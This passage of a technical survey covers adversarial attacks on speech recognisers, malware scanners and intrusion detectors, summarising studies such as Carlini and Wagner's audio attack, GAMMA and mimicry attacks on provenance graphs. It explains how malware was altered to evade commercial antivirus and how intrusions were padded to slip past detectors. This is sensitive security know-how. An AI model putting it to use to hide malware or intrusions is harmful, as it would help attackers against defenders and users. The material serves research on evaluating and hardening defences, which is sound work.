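DeepSpeech's remaining obstacle is the search at the end. Its network was trained with a loss called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which doesn't require a record of which frame contains which letter. CTC adds up the probabilities of all the frame labellings that collapse to the desired phrase, where collapsing means merging repeated symbols and then deleting blanks. The loss is minus the logarithm of this total.

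Suppose a recording has two frames, each with a probability of 0.4 for "a" and 0.6 for blank. The labellings a-a, a-blank and blank-a all collapse to "a", with a total probability of 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64. The empty transcript has a probability of 0.36, so an exact search outputs "a".

An attacker who wants an empty transcript has to lower the probability of "a" in both frames to about 0.29 before the output changes. Until then, the gradient through the search is zero. But the CTC loss for the empty transcript falls smoothly from the first step, so the attacker can follow its gradient instead.

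Carlini and Wagner did this with the full recogniser. They rewrote nothing in the search and differentiated from the CTC loss, through the network and the feature extraction, to the waveform:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTC(x + δ, t), with δ quieter than a limit τ

Here δ is the added sound and t is the phrase the attacker wants. Each time the attack succeeded, they lowered τ and continued. They tried ten wrong phrases on each of 100 recordings and succeeded every time, counting only transcriptions that matched the phrase exactly. The perturbation averaged −31 decibels relative to the recording, so its peak was about 3% of the recording's peak.

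A second version reduced this to −38 decibels, or just over 1%. It held one labelling of the frames fixed and stopped raising a letter's score once that letter was the most likely in its frame. These examples reliably fooled only a greedy decoder, which takes the top symbol in each frame. With beam search, the text was often close to the target but not exact. The two decoders can disagree, as they do on the two-frame recording, where a greedy decoder outputs nothing and a search that adds up the labellings outputs "a". Beam search therefore resisted the quietest attack, but an attacker could overcome it with a somewhat louder one.

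The methods that broke image transformations also worked on sound. Carlini and Wagner treated MP3 compression as the identity in the backward pass and made adversarial examples that survived it, with perturbations about 15 decibels louder. Averaging over random noise made the perturbations about 10 decibels louder. Their examples did not survive being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

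### A hidden Markov model after the network

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues attacked the speech recognition toolkit Kaldi. They also partially reverse engineered the Amazon Echo and found Kaldi inside it. Kaldi's network outputs probabilities for the states of a hidden Markov model, which represents speech as a chain of small sound units. A decoder combines these probabilities with a dictionary and a grammar, and searches a large graph for the most likely words.

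The attacker first works out which sound unit each frame should contain for the decoder to output the chosen text, and uses those units as the network's target labels. The attacker then follows the gradient from the network's output back to the waveform, without differentiating the Markov model or the graph search. If the network outputs the right units, the decoder works normally and produces the attacker's text.

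Schönherr and colleagues chose the units using forced alignment, a Kaldi tool that finds the best timing for a known text in a recording. They also shifted the changes towards frequencies that louder sounds mask from human ears. The table gives the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the attacker's intended text. A lower rate is therefore better for the attacker.

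| Version of the attack | Word error rate | Average audible excess |
|---|---|---|
| Units spaced evenly, no hearing limit | 1.43% | 11.62 dB |
| Units spaced evenly, hearing limit | 64.29% | 7.04 dB |
| Forced alignment, hearing limit | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |

Even crude, evenly spaced targets got past the decoder almost every time. Forced alignment helped mainly by making the attack quieter. The hearing limit constrained the attack more than the Markov model did, and these tests allowed the attack to exceed that limit by up to 20 decibels. With no excess allowed, the word error rate stayed above 100% even after 1,000 steps, though a few examples still worked. With the best settings, the attack succeeded 98% of the time and took under two minutes for a ten-second file.

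### Transfer between recognisers

Both attacks need the recogniser's weights and feed the sound file directly into the software. An attacker without the weights would have to query the system or use a surrogate model. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, found that query attacks needed hundreds of thousands of queries per recording. Query attacks without access to the system's probabilities had changed only single words.

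Attacks using surrogates also failed in the survey's own experiment. Abdullah and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. They took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make 17,243 adversarial versions with target phrases such as "open the door". None transferred to another copy, even when counting the ten most likely transcripts. They then made 239,968 examples with PGD, and none of those transferred either. Examples still failed to transfer when every copy was trained with the same seed.

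They attribute this to graphics processors, which perform calculations in a slightly unpredictable order during training, so that even copies with identical settings learn different decision boundaries. The copies probably do differ for this reason, but it can't be the whole explanation. In another test, the attacker's target was the recogniser's second choice of transcript, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". These examples transferred 6.5% of the time when quiet and 40% when louder. The processors were no more predictable in this test, but the target was much closer to the original transcript. The main experiment also counted only exact copies of the attacker's phrase as successes, so it didn't measure how often the examples made another recogniser produce a different wrong transcript.

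Another survey, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), disputes the conclusion. It reports gradient-based examples that transferred from DeepSpeech to Microsoft's commercial recogniser, and suggests that earlier examples failed to transfer because they contained only weak traces of the target phrase. These examples show that transfer is possible, but they do not refute the finding that standard attacks rarely achieve it.

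Abdullah and colleagues also noted an exception. An earlier attack on Kaldi had transferred to a commercial recogniser from iFlytek, and they guessed that iFlytek had fine-tuned the same public model. Fine-tuning may hardly move the decision boundaries, so adversarial examples could carry over.

### Clues inside the pipeline

Extra stages also give the defender more places to look for an attack. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (Travers, Licollari et al., 2021) argues that earlier research considered only defenders who listen to the audio. The paper studies systems that identify a speaker by voice, which share most of a speech recogniser's early stages.

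The Fourier transform of a real sound always has two matching halves. Attacks that alter the spectrogram directly usually break this symmetry, and one line of code can detect the mismatch. The check has limited value because any ordinary sound file passes it, including an adversarial one. Even an attacker who alters the spectrogram directly can pass it by using a larger perturbation.

Another check covers the highest frequencies. Audio sampled 16,000 times a second can represent sounds up to 8 kHz, but recording equipment removes most sound above 7 kHz. One gradient-free attack puts its changes in that band, where people hear poorly. It reduced a speaker-identification system's accuracy to 31.3%. Filtering out frequencies above 7 kHz raised accuracy to 79.3%, and lowering the cutoff to 6.5 kHz raised it to 92%. However, nobody adapted the attack to the filter. An attacker who knew about it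 could use lower frequencies, though the changes would be easier to hear.

Travers and colleagues built an adaptive attack against spectrogram checks. It searches for a sound that fools the classifier while keeping the spectrogram close to the original. To reduce accuracy to 40%, it had to change the spectrogram half as much as a standard attack, but the waveform 1.25 times as much. Listeners found the sounds from both attacks about equally plausible. The attack was less effective without access to the pipeline, because the attacker's surrogate model has to match the target's intermediate features as well as its final answers. The checks therefore constrain attackers, but mostly those without access to the pipeline.

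### Attacks on the signal processing

The signal processing can also make an attack easier. Engineers designed it to keep what matters for recognising speech, but it doesn't discard exactly what the human ear ignores. Two sounds can therefore seem very different to a person but produce nearly the same features, or sound alike but produce different ones. An attacker can look for such pairs with ordinary audio processing, without computing gradients.

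Abdullah and colleagues report that these attacks took fewer than 15 queries and a few seconds per recording. One attack worked on all 12 systems tested, which used several kinds of model to process the extracted features. The attacks transfer well because many recognisers use similar feature extraction, whereas each network learns its own decision boundaries. Adversarial training may not help either, because a network cannot separate a disguised command from an ordinary one if their features are almost the same.

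At the time of the survey, these attacks could hide a chosen command in audio that sounded like noise, or cause errors in clear speech that the attacker did not choose, but they could not make clear speech produce a chosen command. Even so, someone who tested such a recogniser only with gradient-based attacks would have missed the weakness that transfers most readily to other recognisers.

### Present recognisers

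*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes how recognisers have changed since DeepSpeech. Wav2vec 2.0 still uses CTC, but it learns its features directly from the waveform and replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, which processes the frames together. Whisper keeps a fixed spectrogram but generates the transcript one token at a time, using the earlier tokens as context. Attackers can still avoid the search for the best transcript by following the gradient of the training loss.

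The way Whisper generates text also gives attackers a new target. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) confirms that adding the same short sound to many different recordings can make Whisper end their transcripts early, and shows that smaller versions of Whisper are vulnerable to quieter sounds.

Xie and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer between speech recognisers, using an attack on live speech that must produce each perturbation before the words it will cover are spoken. Examples made on wav2vec 2.0 raised the word error rate of HuBERT, another CTC recogniser, from 2% to as much as 19%. They had almost no effect on a small version of Whisper. Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper can use context to correct damaged sounds, and that its spectrogram differs too much from wav2vec's learned features.

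This is weak evidence that Whisper is robust, because the attack covered only three seconds of each recording. Even PGD with full access to wav2vec 2.0 reached only 17% in the same tests, which suggests that the attacks were far from the strongest possible. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports transfer in the opposite direction, from Whisper to CTC recognisers. Its attack alters learned speech features and converts them back into sound, instead of changing the waveform directly.

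The strongest recent evidence concerns fine-tuned models, the exception that Abdullah and colleagues noticed. Many organisations now adapt a public recogniser to their own language or subject and keep the result private. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) used four public models, including two versions of Whisper, to make adversarial recordings without querying the private models, then tested the recordings on versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, with each sample changed by at most about 4.5% of the recording's average level. The attack aimed only to cause errors, so it doesn't show that a chosen command would transfer.

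Nafez and colleagues also propose a defence that trains the private model on examples made for the public model and on examples made with both models' gradients. The defence lowers the error rate under the original attack to 27.8%. They then tested it against an attacker who knows the defence and uses it to train a surrogate on separate data. Across three models in Polish and Portuguese, the defended recognisers had average word error rates of about 24% under the original attack and 43% under the adaptive attack, compared with 16% on clean speech.

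## Malware scanners: raw-byte networks compared with feature-based trees

An attacker can change a pixel or a sound sample slightly and still have a picture or a recording, but one wrong byte in an instruction can crash a program. It is also hard to say what counts as a small change to a program. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) ask whether a command that writes a file is closer to one that reads a file or to one that writes to the Windows registry, a question with no good answer.

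Malware detection allows an unusually direct comparison because researchers have trained an end-to-end network and a pipeline with no usable gradient on the same files, then attacked both with gradient-free methods. If the pipeline still resists the attacks better, its missing gradient is unlikely to be the whole reason.

### Two detectors for one task

Both detectors score a Windows program without running it and classify it as malware if the score exceeds a threshold.

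MalConv is a convolutional network that reads a file's raw bytes, up to the first 2 MB in the original design and the first 1 MB in the version most often attacked. It looks up each byte in a learned table, called an embedding, that maps each of the 256 possible values to eight numbers. Then 128 filters scan the file in blocks of 500 bytes. Each filter keeps only its strongest response from anywhere in the file, and a final layer turns the 128 responses into a score.

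The other detector comes with EMBER, a 2018 dataset of features from 1.1 million files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still describes it as a widely used benchmark. Ordinary code computes 2,381 features from each file, including its size, header fields, imported functions, counts of certain strings and a histogram of byte values. Gradient-boosted decision trees then compute the score. Engineers use gradients to train the trees, but the finished model has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow.

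### Gradients through trees and bytes

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a file's features, and the results lead to a leaf that holds a number. The ensemble adds up the numbers from its trees. Suppose one tree gives +1 if a file's entropy (how random its bytes look) is at least 7, and −1 otherwise. Another gives +0.5 if the file imports fewer than 20 functions, and −0.8 otherwise. A file with an entropy of 7.4 and 12 imports scores 1.5, and any score above zero means malware. Small changes to either feature leave the score at 1.5, so its slope with respect to each feature is zero. Raising the imports to 20 lowers the score to 0.2, and the file is still classified as malware. Lowering the entropy to 6.9 instead brings the score to −0.5, and the detector misses the file.

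Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed how to find the best such change exactly. They wrote the problem as a set of linear constraints and gave it to a standard solver:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to Σ vᵢ·lᵢ < 0

Here d is the distance between the original feature vector x and the changed one x′. The variable lᵢ is 1 if x′ reaches leaf i and 0 otherwise, and vᵢ is that leaf's value. Further constraints require x′ to reach exactly one leaf in each tree and keep the results of the threshold tests consistent, so that an entropy below 6 is also below 7.

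Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an input that evades a tree ensemble is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every ensemble. But their solver took an acceptable time on ensembles produced by ordinary training. On handwritten digits, boosted trees and random forests were consistently easier to fool than the other models they tested, including a neural network. Later methods, such as the graph search in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024), are faster.

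A zero gradient alone therefore does not make trees robust. Kantchelian and colleagues made boosted trees the most robust model in their comparison by training them on more than 11 million evading examples. That training targeted attacks that change few features, and *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) notes that the training left the trees weaker against attacks measured by the total size of the change.

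MalConv's gradient is interrupted too, at the network's first step. The network treats bytes as categories rather than quantities, so the score has no slope with respect to a byte's value, but it does have one with respect to the eight numbers that represent each byte in the embedding. An attacker can follow that slope and then choose a real byte whose numbers are close to the result. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two numbers per byte, in which byte 0 is (1, 2) and byte 1 is (1, 5). If the gradient moves byte 0 to (1, 4.5), which matches no byte, the attacker picks byte 1, the closest match. Attacks on text similarly have to convert their results back to real words from a dictionary.

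Demetrio and colleagues tried several gradient attacks of this kind on 104 malware samples, changing only bytes that do not affect what a program does. Most worked well on MalConv, including one that changed only 58 bytes. Another attack optimized entirely in the embedding and converted the result to bytes only at the end. The conversion weakened it because the nearest real bytes did not always have the intended effect.

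One attack failed on MalConv because the gradient was almost entirely zero at the bytes the attack could change. This is likely in MalConv because only the block with the highest activation for each filter affects the score. At most 128 blocks of 500 bytes, about 6% of a 1 MB input, can therefore have a nonzero gradient. When Demetrio and colleagues made the same kind of change using queries instead of gradients, they evaded MalConv. MalConv is an end-to-end network, but its gradient was still masked, so a researcher who tried only the gradient version of this attack would have overestimated the network's robustness.

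### Query attacks on both detectors

Gradient attacks can't run on the EMBER trees, so Demetrio and colleagues tested whether files made to fool the byte networks would also fool the trees. None of these transfer attacks had any effect. They probably changed too little, since raw byte counts are only a small part of what the trees examine. Query attacks with up to 3,000 queries per file also failed, except one called GAMMA.

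Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, introduced GAMMA, which adds content from harmless programs to a malicious one. The added content never runs. The attack solves

minimise f(x ⊕ s) + λ·C(s)

where f is the detector's malware score, x is the program and s lists how much of each piece of harmless content to add. The symbol ⊕ stands for adding it, C(s) is the number of bytes added and λ sets the penalty for size. A genetic algorithm keeps the best of ten candidates, mixes and mutates them, and queries the detector again. If the detector returns only labels, the algorithm discards every candidate that the detector catches and shrinks those that get through.

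Before the attack, the trees detected 95% of malware and MalConv detected 69%. Both falsely flagged just under 4% of harmless files. The table shows the share of 500 malware files that each detector still caught after the attack.

| How GAMMA added content | Answers from detector | Queries | EMBER trees | MalConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the file | Scores | 500 | 28% | 6% |
| As new sections | Scores | 500 | 14% | 4% |
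| As new sections | Labels only | 30 | 31% | 4% |
| As new sections | Labels only | 500 | 21% | 4% |

The trees were harder to evade than MalConv, but an attacker with 500 queries still got most malware past them. An attacker who saw only the trees' labels evaded them about two times in three with thirty queries. Label-only attacks on photographs usually need thousands of queries, but they have to keep the change almost invisible. GAMMA doesn't have that constraint because people don't look at a program's bytes as they do a picture, and in these tests it added between 0.5 and 1.2 MB per file.

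The ranking depends on letting the attacker add this much data. When a heavy size penalty held the additions to about 300 KB at the end of the file, the trees caught 52% and MalConv 63%. Detection had fallen from its starting rate by 43 percentage points for the trees and only six for MalConv.

A newer benchmark, *EXE-Bench*, makes a fairer comparison. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same set of about 600,000 files and set the ordinary ones to a 1% false alarm rate. They attacked the detectors with several methods, including GAMMA, using 5,000 malware files and up to 500 queries for each attack. Their robustness score is roughly the detection rate averaged over increasing numbers of changed bytes, where 1 is perfect. The accuracy column gives the F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms.

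| Detector | Accuracy (F1) | Accuracy on files from 2019–2022 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER trees | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn, reads the first 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv, reads the first 500 KB | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| ResNet18, treats the file as an image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

MalConv and the trees were equally accurate on ordinary test files, so accuracy does not explain the gap in robustness. The trees' benchmark score of 0.80 is not directly comparable to the 14% detection rate under GAMMA in 2020. The 14% comes from one attack at its strongest setting, while the benchmark averages over weak and strong attacks, some of which added empty sections.

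BBDnn nearly matches the trees, although it reads raw bytes. Much of its score probably comes from ignoring everything after the first 100 KB, since most of what a large attack adds falls outside that window. Its resistance to those additions is real, but *Adversarial EXEmples* found the same design vulnerable to attacks that changed bytes near the start of the file. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that if someone hides malicious code near the end of a large harmless program, a detector that cuts the file short receives the same input as it would from the harmless program alone. Versions of BBDnn designed to be provably robust scored just 0.45 to 0.62, even though the benchmark tested them only with files made to fool other models.

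### What protects the trees

The trees' flat score surface does not seem to be what protects them. If GAMMA depended on small changes in the score, hiding the score should have made the attack less effective. But at the same size penalty, the trees detected 22% of files when GAMMA had access to scores and 21% when it had only labels.

The features are a better explanation. An attacker who adds bytes to a file changes its byte histogram, but many other features, such as the functions the program imports, stay the same. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) gives more direct evidence from boosted trees trained on two sets of features and attacked with black-box methods. The trees scored 75.0% for robustness with EMBER features and 99.0% with a set chosen by hand. However, the hand-picked features lowered the detector's ROC AUC (the chance that it scores a random malicious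 file above a random harmless one) from 97.5% to 92.3%.

The same paper tested monotonic trees, whose score can never fall when a feature's value rises. This ought to stop attacks that only add content, but with EMBER features robustness was slightly lower, at 73.5%. This is probably because EMBER's byte histogram records each byte value's share of the file, so adding some bytes lowers the share of all the others, which can lower the score.

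In EXE-Bench, the feature-based trees also kept much more of their accuracy than MalConv did on programs from roughly one to four years after the newest training data. Its training files still date from 2017 or earlier, though, and it does not yet use the *EMBER2024* (2025) dataset.

### Files that must still run

Kantchelian and colleagues' solver returns a feature vector, but an attacker needs a working program, and there may be no program with those features. Pierazzi and colleagues describe this as the inverse feature-mapping problem.

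Suppose 20% of the bytes in a 1 MB malicious file are zero, and the solver finds that the trees would classify a 1 MB file with 10% zeros as benign. An attacker who can only add content must add 1 MB of nonzero bytes to reach 10%, which makes the file 2 MB. The attacker therefore can't produce the solver's feature vector, and the nearest one available has a different file size. Whether it evades the trees depends on how they treat larger files.

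Such side effects do not always hurt the attacker. GAMMA worked better against the trees when it added new sections than when it appended content to the file, apparently because a new section also changes the features that describe the file's structure. *PAD* (2023), a paper on defending Android malware detectors, found in preliminary tests that side effects did not noticeably weaken attacks on one refined set of features.

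Pierazzi and colleagues confirmed that working programs can evade a feature-based detector. They transplanted code between apps to attack the Android malware classifier DREBIN and a hardened version of it. Using a collection of 170,000 apps, they evaded both classifiers and produced each adversarial app in only a few minutes on average.

The attacker can submit only working programs, but this restriction does not fix the classifier's errors. If the classifier labels a region of feature space as benign and that region contains even one working malicious program, the classifier is wrong about that program, whether or not anyone has built it. If a test finds no such program, the search may simply have had too few ways of changing a file.

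An altered file that no longer works should not count as a successful evasion, so attacks can look better than they are when nobody checks this. GAMMA skips the slow step of running every altered file because it uses only changes that should leave a program's behaviour the same. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises attacks on network traffic for often not testing whether the altered traffic still does harm.

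### Scanners with several stages

Commercial antivirus products combine several methods and keep the details secret. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues took 200 malware files, used GAMMA to alter them against the EMBER trees, and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 scanners. On average, 46.6 scanners detected each original file and 34.5 detected the altered version. Adding 50 KB of random bytes instead lowered the average to 40.8, so nearly half of the drop may have had little to do with GAMMA's optimisation. GAMMA reduced one leading scanner's detection rate from 93.5% to 30.5%, but another's only from 83.5% to 73.0%. Nobody had optimised the files against these products, so the results are a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

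Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a similar open system to see what each stage contributes. It first compares a file with signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware. If the signatures do not settle the matter, boosted trees examine the file using EMBER features. Files that the trees do not flag go to an emulator, which imitates a Windows machine and records what the program tries to do. A neural network then classifies the record.

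In the most thorough version of the system, signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker did not know them, but about 25% when the attacker knew them and could avoid triggering them. Most of this stage's protection therefore came from secrecy, as with the hidden cropping and resizing in front of image classifiers. Attackers may be able to learn the signatures, because vendors often store them on customers' own machines.

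The emulator stage helped only if its network had trained on the full dataset. To save time, some versions of the system skipped the emulator when the trees classified a file as harmless with high confidence. The version of these that trained fastest still caught about 96% of ordinary malware with 1% false alarms. But an attacker could get past the whole system by fooling only the trees. The emulator's network, trained on far fewer examples, also stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

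Ponte and colleagues designed their adversarial files to evade the signatures and the trees, or imitations of them, and then tested the files on the complete system. They did not run a query attack on the complete system because emulation takes about 8.1 seconds per file. If all 500 queries reached the emulator, attacking one file would take about 68 minutes, and attacking all 700 test files would take about 33 days for each of the 37 versions they tested. A real attacker may have only one program to disguise and could wait an hour. The delay therefore makes the system much harder to evaluate than to attack, so Ponte and colleagues treat their robustness figures as upper limits.

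## Intrusion detectors built from recurrent networks and autoencoders

An intrusion detector monitors a computer while programs are running and raises an alarm when their activity looks suspicious, whereas a malware scanner usually judges a file before it runs. Records of real intrusions are scarce and attackers keep changing their methods, so many intrusion detectors learn only what normal activity looks like and flag whatever differs too much from it.

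Intruders can respond by disguising their attacks as normal activity. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) introduced this technique, called a mimicry attack, and used it to defeat a published detector. One well-known detector of the time compared short sequences of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, with sequences from approved programs. An intruder could pad an attack with calls that did nothing until its sequences matched the approved ones.

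Newer detectors represent a computer's activity as a provenance graph, in which processes, files and network connections are nodes, and recorded events, such as a process reading a file, are edges. The graph shows which events led to which, so an attacker mimicking normal activity has more to imitate. Some of these detectors analyse the graph with recurrent networks or autoencoders, which are differentiable models in the middle of a pipeline of otherwise ordinary code.

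### How SIGL raises an alarm

*SIGL* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2020) presents an intrusion detector for software installation. Installers often run with administrator rights, and an attacker may tamper with one before its maker signs it. In 2017, 2.27 million people downloaded a version of the cleaning tool CCleaner that contained an attacker's code.

SIGL builds a graph of the whole installation. It starts from the newly installed program and works backwards through the system log, adding every process and file that contributed to the program, until it reaches the downloaded installer.

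SIGL then gives each node a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding. It takes random walks along the graph's edges and applies word2vec, a language-processing method that gives similar embeddings to words found in similar contexts. The "words" are parts of path names, such as "windows" or "system32", and a node's embedding is a normalised sum of the embeddings of its path's parts. Two system libraries in the same folder therefore get similar embeddings. A temporary file with a random name still gets a meaningful embedding, based on its folder and its neighbours in the graph.

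The next stage is a graph LSTM, a recurrent network like DeepSpeech's, except that information passes along the edges of a graph instead of from one audio frame to the next. For each process v it computes a hidden state from the process's own embedding x_v and the hidden states of the nodes that lead to it. A feed-forward decoder D then tries to reproduce the embedding:

h_v = LSTM(x_v, {h_u : u → v}),  x̂_v = D(h_v),  e_v = ‖x_v − x̂_v‖²

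Here e_v is the reconstruction error, written as a squared distance. Han and colleagues trained the network only on normal installations, so it learns to reproduce ordinary processes where they usually appear. A malicious process should give a larger error. MagNet used autoencoders in the same way to reject unusual images.

Some harmless processes are also hard to reproduce, so SIGL needs a threshold that allows for them. It sorts the errors in each installation and splits them into groups at the largest gaps. Suppose five processes have errors of 9, 8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The first two form the top group, with an average of 8.5. SIGL computes this average for each of a set of harmless installations and sets the threshold three standard deviations above the mean of those averages. If the mean is 9 and the standard deviation is 1, the threshold is 12, and an installation whose top group averages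 8.5 raises no alarm.

Han and colleagues tested SIGL on 625 malicious installers, most of which they made by combining ordinary installers with real malware. SIGL caught 99% of them, and 94% of its alarms were correct. StreamSpot, the competing detector with the highest share of correct alarms, caught only 52% of the installers. For 19 of the 20 programs, SIGL needed fewer than 90 normal installations as training data.

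### Where the gradient stops

Everything from the embeddings to the reconstruction error is differentiable. If J is the Jacobian of x̂_v with respect to x_v, then

∂e_v/∂x_v = 2(I − J)ᵀ(x_v − x̂_v)

The identity matrix I appears because the embedding is both the network's input and the target it must reproduce. An attacker with SIGL's weights could compute this gradient with one backward pass, and the recurrent part would be no more of an obstacle than recurrence was in speech recognition.

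But an intruder cannot set the embeddings directly, since they are computed from path names and events. Both are discrete, so the gradient cannot be followed from the embeddings back to real activity. The same gap between problem space and feature space protects some malware scanners. Side effects are also hard to avoid, because one extra event adds an edge, may add a node, and can change the hidden state of every process downstream.

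The step that groups errors at the other end of the pipeline isn't smooth either, but an attacker could ignore it and try to lower the errors of individual processes. People attacking speech recognisers avoided the word search in a similar way, by using the gradient of the training loss.

A gradient could still guide an attack on SIGL. In principle, an attacker could treat each possible event as a number between 0 and 1, use the gradient to find the events that would lower the error most, and then test real events on the real pipeline. Han and colleagues did not try such an attack because they excluded white-box attackers from their tests.

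### SIGL's own robustness test

Han and colleagues tested two weaker attackers instead. One had sample graphs of normal and malicious installations but no access to SIGL. It disguised the malicious processes by giving them the features of normal ones and matching how many files the normal ones used and how many processes they started. The disguise affected SIGL's results for only some of the 20 programs. Han and colleagues explain that a malicious process also influences the nodes around it, so changing that process alone leaves traces elsewhere.

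The other attacker could submit graphs and see whether SIGL flagged them. It used reinforcement learning, trying many changes to the graphs and receiving a reward whenever SIGL missed a malicious one. After training on malicious Skype installations, it attacked all the programs. The number of malicious installations SIGL missed stayed the same for Skype and most other programs, rose by one for TeamViewer, and fell by one for Firefox.

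This result is weaker than it sounds because the attacker trained on only two malicious Skype installations, 5% of the 40 available. Its best changes did not reliably lower anomaly scores even for Skype installations, which it had trained on. The search made so little progress against its own target that the result doesn't show whether a better search would succeed.

Han and colleagues suggest that the attack failed because installation graphs differ in structure from the citation and social networks where it had worked before, and because an intruder can make fewer kinds of change. The limit on changes could give SIGL some real protection, but the difference in structure may only mean that the attack was badly suited to the task.

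Han and colleagues left out white-box attackers because, they reasoned, intruders can rarely obtain a model's parameters and gradients. That is probably true of most intruders, but the evaluation therefore lacks the attack most likely to distinguish a robust network from one whose adversarial examples are merely hard to find. Han and colleagues call the evaluation incomplete. They also describe two ways to evade SIGL without fooling its network. Malicious code could enter a legitimate process through a route that their prototype does not log, or an installer could leave malware on the disk to run later.

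### Attacks on the graph summary

Three years later, Goyal, Han and colleagues examined whether mimicry still worked against provenance graphs in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*. Xueyuan Han, the first author of the SIGL paper, was on both teams.

After designing their own attacks, Goyal and colleagues checked whether general attacks on graph models would have done as well. Of the twelve they surveyed, eight did not fit the detectors under study because they targeted models that label single nodes. Two of the remaining four used gradients. They judged that these two might work against SIGL but not against the seven other detectors in their survey, because the attacks require a graph neural network and those detectors compare counts, rare paths or clusters. They did not test this, but if they are right, most of the field's detectors could have passed a gradient-based test without being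 robust.

Only one general attack seemed ready to use, a reinforcement-learning method called RL-S2V. Han and colleagues had based their attack against SIGL on it. Goyal and colleagues ran it against StreamSpot, one of the simpler detectors, for seven days in each of several configurations, and it never evaded detection.

The scale of the task explains much of this failure. RL-S2V's inventors had tested it with at most one change to a graph, and told Goyal and colleagues that it was unlikely to work here. Evading StreamSpot took more than 100,000 changes. The method's default settings would have needed about 10,000 GB of memory, and the test machine had 64 GB, so Goyal and colleagues cut the number of stored past states from 50,000 to 10. Each training step then took about 17 minutes, so the method completed only 604 steps in a week, compared with about three million when it made one change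 at a time.

Goyal and colleagues tested their own attacks, which exploit the way each detector summarises a graph. A computer can produce millions of events, so the detector has to reduce them to a summary short enough to compare with past activity. It usually does this by splitting the graph into small neighbourhoods or short paths and then combining the pieces, and an intruder can exploit both steps.

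Cutting the graph into small neighbourhoods removes context. The full graph records that an intruder started some activity, but a small neighbourhood may not reach back far enough to include this. Ordinary activity then looks the same whether an intruder or a user started it.

Combining the pieces lets ordinary activity hide the intrusion. Suppose the summary is an average over k malicious pieces, whose embeddings average a, and n ordinary pieces, whose embeddings average b. Then

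m = (k·a + n·b)/(k + n),  ‖m − b‖ = k/(k + n) · ‖a − b‖

With 100 malicious pieces of activity and 900 ordinary ones, the summary lies 10% of the way from normal to malicious. With the same 100 malicious pieces and 9,900 ordinary ones, it lies 1% of the way. Unlike an image attacker who can change the input only by a fixed amount, this attacker can keep adding harmless activity, which moves the summary closer and closer to normal.

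Some detectors avoid averaging by examining only the most unusual activity. ProvDetector, for example, keeps the 20 rarest paths in each graph. But some normal paths are rare too, and an intruder can use them to displace the malicious paths from those 20. The detector then selects paths that it would not classify as malicious.

Goyal and colleagues applied these ideas to 100 recorded attacks. The five detectors they tested missed every one, although the intrusions were unchanged. Preparing and inserting one attempt against StreamSpot took 1.8 seconds. StreamSpot had resisted RL-S2V for a week but had almost no resistance to an attack designed for it, so SIGL's resistance to a learning attack similar to RL-S2V is poor evidence of robustness.

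Some attacks did require a lot of extra activity. To hide every attack from StreamSpot, Goyal and colleagues added about 300,000 events, roughly as many as an entire normal recording contained. A simple count of events would not have exposed the additions, because the original attack recordings were only about a tenth as long as the normal ones. Choosing better ordinary activity to add reduced the number of extra events to about 40,000. In a more realistic recording from an exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, 80,000 extra events were enough, less than 2% of the total.

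The attacker did not need to know the detectors' exact settings. Goyal and colleagues changed one important setting in each of three detectors without updating the attacks, and evasion still succeeded every time, except against one version of ProvDetector, where the success rate fell to 86%. A combination of their attacks also evaded StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector running side by side.

Most of these tests edited recorded graphs, so they don't show whether an intruder could produce the same activity on a real computer. Goyal and colleagues therefore attacked a virtual machine through a browser flaw and generated ordinary activity by visiting legitimate websites. When they had access to the victim's logs, their attack evaded all three detectors they tried. Without the logs, it evaded StreamSpot and Unicorn completely. ProvDetector raised no alarm either, but some of the decoy visits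 appeared among its 20 most unusual paths, where an analyst might have noticed them.

### What the attacks imply for SIGL

SIGL's code was not public, so Goyal and colleagues built their own graph autoencoder. They also wanted a detector for a whole computer, whereas SIGL examines only the relatively small and predictable graph of one installation. Their version replaced SIGL's graph LSTM with a graph convolutional network, which combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. The detector missed all 100 attacks after they adjusted the mix of activity around nodes in the graph.

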